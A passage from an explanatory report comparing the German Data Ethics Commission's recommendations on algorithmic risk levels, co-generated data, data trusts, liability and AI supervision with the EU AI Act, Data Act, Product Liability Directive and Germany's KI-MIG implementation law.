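| Live access for authorities | Possible at Level 4 | None, but authorities can demand documents, logs and in some cases source code |
| Labelling | From Level 2, and at any level if people might mistake a machine for a human | For chatbots, deepfakes and some other systems, and for many high-risk decisions about people |
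| Bans | Systems with untenable potential for harm | A list of prohibited practices |

The difference in scope matters for bank customers refused a loan because of a crude points formula, since the opinion was meant to protect them too. The 2021 proposal defined AI in terms that Wendehorst called extremely broad, but the final Act leaves out software that only follows rules written by humans. The points formula may well fall outside the Act, while a credit-scoring system that learns from data is on the high-risk list.

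The online shop with personalised prices would probably be at Level 3 or 4 of the German pyramid, depending on its market power. The Act's high-risk list does not include personalised pricing, except in life and health insurance, although Wendehorst had proposed including it in 2020. The list does not depend on market power, so the shop's growth would make no difference under the Act.

The Act still uses some criteria like the opinion's. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, much as the opinion defines potential for harm. Before adding a use to the high-risk list, the European Commission must consider factors such as the number of people affected, imbalances of power and whether the result can be reversed. Companies can also argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk because, for instance, it only performs a narrow preparatory task. But companies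 normally start from the list, so most avoid the scoring exercise that critics of the pyramid had feared.

The Act departs further from the Data Ethics Commission's scheme on prior checks. A provider of recruitment software can normally carry out the conformity assessment itself, whereas the scheme would have allowed an authority to refuse approval. Wendehorst objected to this in 2021. The Act requires an outside assessor mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need one under other laws. The bans also differ, since autonomous weapons, Hansen's example for Level 5, are outside the Act because it does not apply to military uses.

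On some points, the final text is closer to the opinion than the proposal was. Wendehorst had asked why the ban on social scoring covered only public authorities, and the final ban covers companies as well. She had also pointed out that the proposal gave affected people no right to an explanation. The Act gives them one for many decisions that rely on a high-risk system and seriously affect them, even if a human makes the final decision. This partly closes the gap that the Data Ethics Commission saw in the GDPR, which focuses on fully automated decisions. The European Parliament and the member states negotiated these changes, which the pyramid in the 2021 slides does not show.

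### Where a general-purpose model belongs

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are hard to place on either pyramid because their developers release them before anyone knows all the settings in which people will use them. The same model can help one person write a poem and help a company rank job applicants. Both schemes can classify these uses individually. The poem carries hardly any risk, while the ranking is a high-risk use under the Act and would probably have a high criticality under the opinion.

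The Data Ethics Commission insisted on judging the whole sociotechnical system, which is harder when one organisation develops a model and another uses it. A bank or employer knows the setting but little about how the model was trained, while the developer knows more about the training but cannot foresee every use. A scheme that assesses applications individually also has difficulty with a flaw that thousands of them inherit from one model.

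ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the Act was already under negotiation. According to the Grenoble chair, some proposals would have put all general-purpose AI in the high-risk category, but opponents replied that most everyday uses were harmless. The legislators settled on separate duties for the providers of such models, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In early 2024 the chair thought probably only GPT-4 and Google's Gemini exceeded the threshold, but many models have passed it since. The amount of computation gives some indication of a model's likely capabilities but not of its use, so the threshold is a different kind of test from the rest of the pyramid.

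Experts disagree on where to draw the new category. Some members of the Grenoble chair wanted it above high risk, since a failure could spread through society. The chair eventually put it below, because the harm is uncertain and these models need no conformity assessment before release. Wendehorst's slides from January 2024 show it separately, as a risk that comes from generality. Her version seems the clearest, since a powerful model can also be part of a high-risk system and then belongs in both categories.

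The chair concluded that the invention of systemic risk had saved the risk-based approach. That is true if "risk-based" means that duties increase with estimated danger, but less convincing if it means judging each system by its likely harm in context, as the Data Ethics Commission intended, because for most systems the Act relies on a judgement that legislators made in advance about a whole category of uses.

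### The Act in practice

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the original timetable, most high-risk rules were to follow in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later.

Classification has remained difficult despite the lists. The policy brief *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) reports general support for sorting AI by risk. But it also reports that classifying systems is uncertain and burdensome, and that loopholes and misclassification are a danger. It adds that risk depends on context, which was the Data Ethics Commission's reason for preferring criteria to a list.

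In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The rules would then apply by December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and by August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

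## What else did the opinion recommend, and what came of it?

The five-level scheme takes up only a small part of the opinion, which also makes 35 recommendations on data, four on liability, and several on the authorities that should supervise algorithmic systems. Legislators have since acted on most of these in some way, usually at EU level and sometimes against the Data Ethics Commission's advice.

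### Who may use a machine's data?

A modern tractor records data about the soil, the weather and its own engine. Although the farm paid for the tractor and drives it over its own land, the data often go to the manufacturer, who then controls access to them. One way to settle who controls the data would be to name an owner, an idea the European Commission floated in 2017, as Open Future's *The argument against property rights in data* explains. A "data producer's right" would have entitled the owner or long-term user of a device to use the device's non-personal data and authorise others to use them.

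The Data Ethics Commission rejected data ownership because it would solve no existing problem and would create new ones. Many people can use the same data at once, so an exclusive right would let one party shut out others for no good reason. The Commission also opposed giving individuals copyright-like rights to exploit their personal data commercially.

They proposed a more flexible approach for co-generated data, meaning data that several parties helped to produce. A contributor could have a right to see the data, correct them, stop a particular use or, very rarely, share in the profits. Five factors would decide whether the right exists and what form it takes:

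- the party's contribution to generating the data
- the weight of its interest in having the right
- any conflicting interests of others, allowing for safeguards or payment
- the interests of the general public
- the balance of power between the parties

The farm might want to move its soil data to another company's planning software. It contributed a great deal to the data, which come from its land and its work. It also has a strong interest in getting them, because without them it depends on the manufacturer's services. The manufacturer might object that the data reveal trade secrets or cost money to transmit, but a confidentiality agreement or a fee could address those objections. The public benefits from competition between software companies, and a single farm has little power against a large manufacturer. The farm should therefore get its data, perhaps for a fee and without the parts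 that reveal how the engine works.

*Guide to the ALI-ELI Principles for a Data Economy* (Weise, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes a different dispute over a tractor. The manufacturer puts the soil data into a database for people who want to buy farmland, and the farm wants this to stop. Serious harm to the farm would count strongly in its favour but would not normally be enough. The farm must also have helped to produce the data for a purpose incompatible with this use, and it must be one that could not reasonably have been expected to help if it had foreseen the harm.

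The guide explains principles that the European Law Institute developed with its American counterpart. Wendehorst co-wrote the guide and was one of the two reporters who drafted the principles. According to Weise and colleagues, the Data Ethics Commission adopted the principles' approach to co-generated data "in its entirety". The origin of this part of the opinion is therefore much clearer than that of the pyramid.

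The lawyers van Erp and Swinnen (2022) argue in *The legal status of co-generated data* that long-standing principles of property law could still help to regulate access to such data. They look, for example, at the rules for goods that several owners have mixed together. Such rules might give more predictable results than five factors without fixed weights, though they were made for things that only one person can use at a time.

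### Access rights and the Data Act

The members were much more cautious about a general right to other companies' data. They pointed out that access is most useful to companies that already have the most data and the best infrastructure, so a law meant to help small firms could strengthen the largest. They preferred to start with model contracts and voluntary sharing, encouraged by tax breaks or advantages in public procurement. If that failed, legislators could create access rights for individual sectors, each after a full impact assessment. The members also wanted the German Civil Code to require companies in the same supply chain to negotiate fair access.

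The digital industry association Bitkom preferred this part of the opinion to the pyramid. Bitkom (2020) welcomed the rejection of data ownership and agreed that companies should have no general duty to share data. But it wanted contracts to settle access to data, and Bitkom (2019) had already argued that freedom of contract provided enough access. It opposed stricter rules on standard contract terms, saying that companies were already choosing foreign law to avoid the German rules. The argument is reasonable for two companies of similar size but does little for the farm, which can usually only accept the manufacturer's terms or buy another tractor.

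Bitkom also objected to the commission's demand that online services offer consumers a reasonable alternative to releasing their data for commercial use, such as a paid version. It called requiring services to offer a paid version a disproportionate intrusion that would hurt every business funded by advertising, and warned that poorer users might be unable to afford the more private option. The EU's Court of Justice came closer to the commission's view in 2023. In a case between Meta and the German competition authority, it held that users who refuse certain data processing must have an equivalent alternative, if necessary for an appropriate fee.

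The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data they generate. Wöbbeking and Andjic summarise "product data" as digital records that arise directly or indirectly from using the product, including automatic sensor readings. The farm can get this data free of charge and tell the manufacturer to pass it to the software company, which may have to pay. The manufacturer needs a contract with the farm to use non-personal data. It also may not use the data to gain insights into the farm's finances or production that could undermine the farm's commercial position, so the database for land buyers would be hard to defend.

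Wendehorst said in January 2024 that the EU had adopted the theory of co-generated data but had not followed the advice to proceed cautiously. The Data Act covers all sectors at once. Its drafters argued, in recitals reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)68* (2022), that small companies often lack digital skills and that data holders frequently restrict access. The Act does address the commission's worry about the largest companies, because platforms the EU has designated as "gatekeepers" cannot receive data under this right.

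Weise and colleagues also see their approach reflected in the Data Act, and report that they had answered the public consultation and met European Commission officials. In one of their examples, a tyre maker wants data on how its tyres wear on the road, and the car manufacturer refuses because it might make tyres itself one day. Under the five factors, the tyre maker has a strong claim because it helped generate the data and wants to improve its product, though it would have to pay for safeguards such as anonymisation to protect drivers. But the Data Act gives the tyre maker no such claim because it is not a user of the car, so it has to persuade drivers to request the data for it. The legislators replaced a balancing test for every contributor with a fixed right for users, which is easier to apply but helps fewer parties.

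### Data trusts

The Data Ethics Commission used the term "data trust" for a wide range of services that manage data on other people's behalf, from simple dashboards to ones that handle consent for a user. Its members hoped these services would give people control without overwhelming them with decisions, but feared that an operator might claim to act for its users while pursuing its own financial interests. They therefore wanted EU rules that would secure the functions a trust needs to work and protect users from such operators.

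The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, mostly does the second. A company that brokers data must notify an authority, run the service through a separate legal entity and refrain from using the data for its own purposes. Wendehorst noted that this model of data trust differs from the Data Ethics Commission's. She did not explain the difference on her slides, but it is probably that the Act does little to give these services powers of their own. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the rules into the Data Act and making registration voluntary.

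Germany took a small step of its own to reduce cookie banners. Since April 2025, an ordinance has allowed officially recognised services to store people's cookie choices and pass them on to websites. Websites do not have to use these services, so the banners remain.

### Liability for autonomous systems

The opinion also uses a bank that mistakenly refuses someone a loan to illustrate liability. If an employee confuses two customers' files, German law treats the employee's fault as the bank's own. If an autonomous system makes the mistake, the bank might argue that it chose and maintained the software carefully and that no human did anything wrong. The Data Ethics Commission wanted to rule out this defence, so recommendation 74 would make the bank at least as liable as if it had used an employee.

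This would stop companies from escaping liability by replacing staff with software. But courts would face a difficult comparison, because a system can make fewer mistakes than people overall and still make one that no careful employee would.

The members rejected the idea of making the system itself liable as an "electronic person", which the European Parliament had raised in 2017. They called the idea ethically indefensible if it rested on a supposed equivalence between humans and machines, and thought it would solve none of the problems if it merely created a new type of company. They expected that the EU would need to amend its 1980s Product Liability Directive and might also need new rules on liability with or without fault.

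The Bavarian metal and electrical industry associations, bayme vbm (2020), saw no need for these changes and argued that existing law could already settle the main cases fairly. They did want clarification on software updates and on what counts as a defect in software.

The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in October 2024. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so its manufacturer can be liable for a defect without being at fault. A defect can also arise after sale, through an update or because the system continues to learn. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In December 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill for a new Product Liability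 Act.

None of this helps the bank's customer much, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not the purely financial loss from a refused loan. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault, including some against companies that use AI. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Even that proposal did not contain the Data Ethics Commission's rule on human assistants. Wendehorst had listed how to attribute AI's actions as an unsolved problem a year earlier.

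### Who supervises AI in Germany?

In recommendations 55 and 56, the Data Ethics Commission wanted supervision to remain mainly with the authorities that already know each sector, such as finance or medicine. A national centre of competence for algorithmic systems would support them with technical and regulatory expertise, so that each authority wouldn't need to build its own team of specialists.

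Germany now has a structure much like this. The AI Act required member states to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but the German cabinet did not adopt its bill until 11 February 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The law, known as the KI-MIG, took effect on 29 July 2026 and makes the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates telecoms and energy networks, the main market surveillance authority for AI.

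The full text, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), leaves many systems to other authorities. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI that banks use in regulated business, so it would be responsible for the credit check. Existing product authorities remain responsible for their products, and state authorities oversee the media and the states' own use of AI. A coordination and competence centre at the Federal Network Agency helps all of them with complex decisions on request. The AI Act does not require such a centre, so this is one of the closest matches between the opinion and a German law. But the centre covers only AI as the Act defines it, while the commission also wanted help with simpler algorithms.

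Klaus Müller, vzbv's representative on the Data Ethics Commission, was still president of the agency when the law took effect. In Bundesnetzagentur (2026), he promises to protect fundamental rights and promote innovation. The law also makes the president chair of a three-member chamber for sensitive areas such as law enforcement, migration and the courts. The chamber takes no instructions and reports to parliament every year. Its other two members are the agency's vice-presidents, so it is independent mainly of the government, not of the agency.

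The rules for the tax authorities are weaker. If the agency suspects that a federal finance authority's tax software breaks the AI Act, it can act only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two do not agree within a deadline, the case passes to the ministry. This can leave the ministry judging its own administration, although the Data Ethics Commission had asked the state to be especially careful with algorithms and act as a role model.

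Bitkom called it pragmatic to combine one central agency with several specialised authorities, provided they work together quickly and reliably. A Bundestag committee wanted the government to evaluate the structure within 18 months of the law taking effect.

### Two reviews by insiders

vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2020) appeared in April 2020, when Müller still ran the federation. It selected ten topics from the opinion and rated the plans of the German government and the European Commission on a five-step scale, from "not" to "fully" implemented. Three received the lowest rating: individual explanations of decisions, published risk assessments and the competence centre. Five topics, including data trusts and the risk-based approach, were "barely" implemented. Data portability and documentation were "partly" implemented, and nothing scored higher.

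Wendehorst was far more positive in January 2024. After reviewing the whole opinion, she concluded that the overwhelming majority of its recommendations had been addressed "in one form or another", mostly by the EU. In Germany, she saw progress almost only where interest groups applied considerable pressure.

The dates explain much of the contrast. vzbv was judging consultation papers and strategies six months after the opinion, while Wendehorst could cite finished laws and an agreed draft of the AI Act. Several of vzbv's low ratings would be higher today, most obviously the one for the competence centre. On credit scoring, where vzbv saw barely any progress, the Court of Justice held in December 2023 that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. This extends the GDPR's protection to some of the algorithm-driven decisions that worried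 the Data Ethics Commission.

The two reviews also measured different things. Wendehorst asked whether anybody had addressed a recommendation, so the Data Act counts even where it goes against the advice. vzbv asked how far plans matched the recommendations, but it chose topics that matter to consumers and sometimes scored them by its own preferences. For example, it welcomed as progress the European Commission's plan to consider a wider right to data portability, although the opinion had called an expansion premature until someone had studied its effect on market power.

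Both reviewers were assessing work they had helped to write. vzbv had a reason to make the remaining task look large, since it was lobbying for stricter rules, and Wendehorst had a reason to be satisfied with the result. Her list of gaps is therefore especially useful, because it runs against her interest. Some of them have narrowed since:

| Topic | What the opinion wanted | Position since January 2024 |
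|---|---|---|
| Digital inheritance | Protection for private messages that pass to heirs | Open. A 2018 court ruling that gave parents access to their dead daughter's Facebook account still sets the rule |
| Personalised risk assessment | Strict limits on insurance prices based on personal data, including a maximum price difference | Partly closed. The AI Act treats such pricing as high-risk in life and health insurance, but sets no maximum and leaves out car insurance |
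| Privacy-friendly design | Binding duties for manufacturers | Partly closed. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require connected products to process only necessary data from December 2027 |
| Employee data | A law based on a common position of employers and unions | Ministries drafted a bill in October 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed a month later |

Wendehorst listed employee data as an issue on which action had been announced, rather than as an unsolved one. Bitkom opposed a special law on employee data because it considered the GDPR sufficient. Bitkom agreed that providers needed clearer rules on digital inheritance and suggested a certificate of inheritance for digital matters.

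As of January 2024, Germany had also not made the Civil Code amendments on data. They would matter less now that the Data Act gives users a direct right and restricts unfair contract terms between companies, though a supplier such as the tyre maker would still benefit from a duty to negotiate.

Wendehorst thought that events had overtaken almost all of the opinion's recommendations. She thought a new body should concentrate on a few themes, such as digitalisation and democracy, rather than update the opinion point by point. It would need a largely new assignment and some new members, above all from the social sciences.
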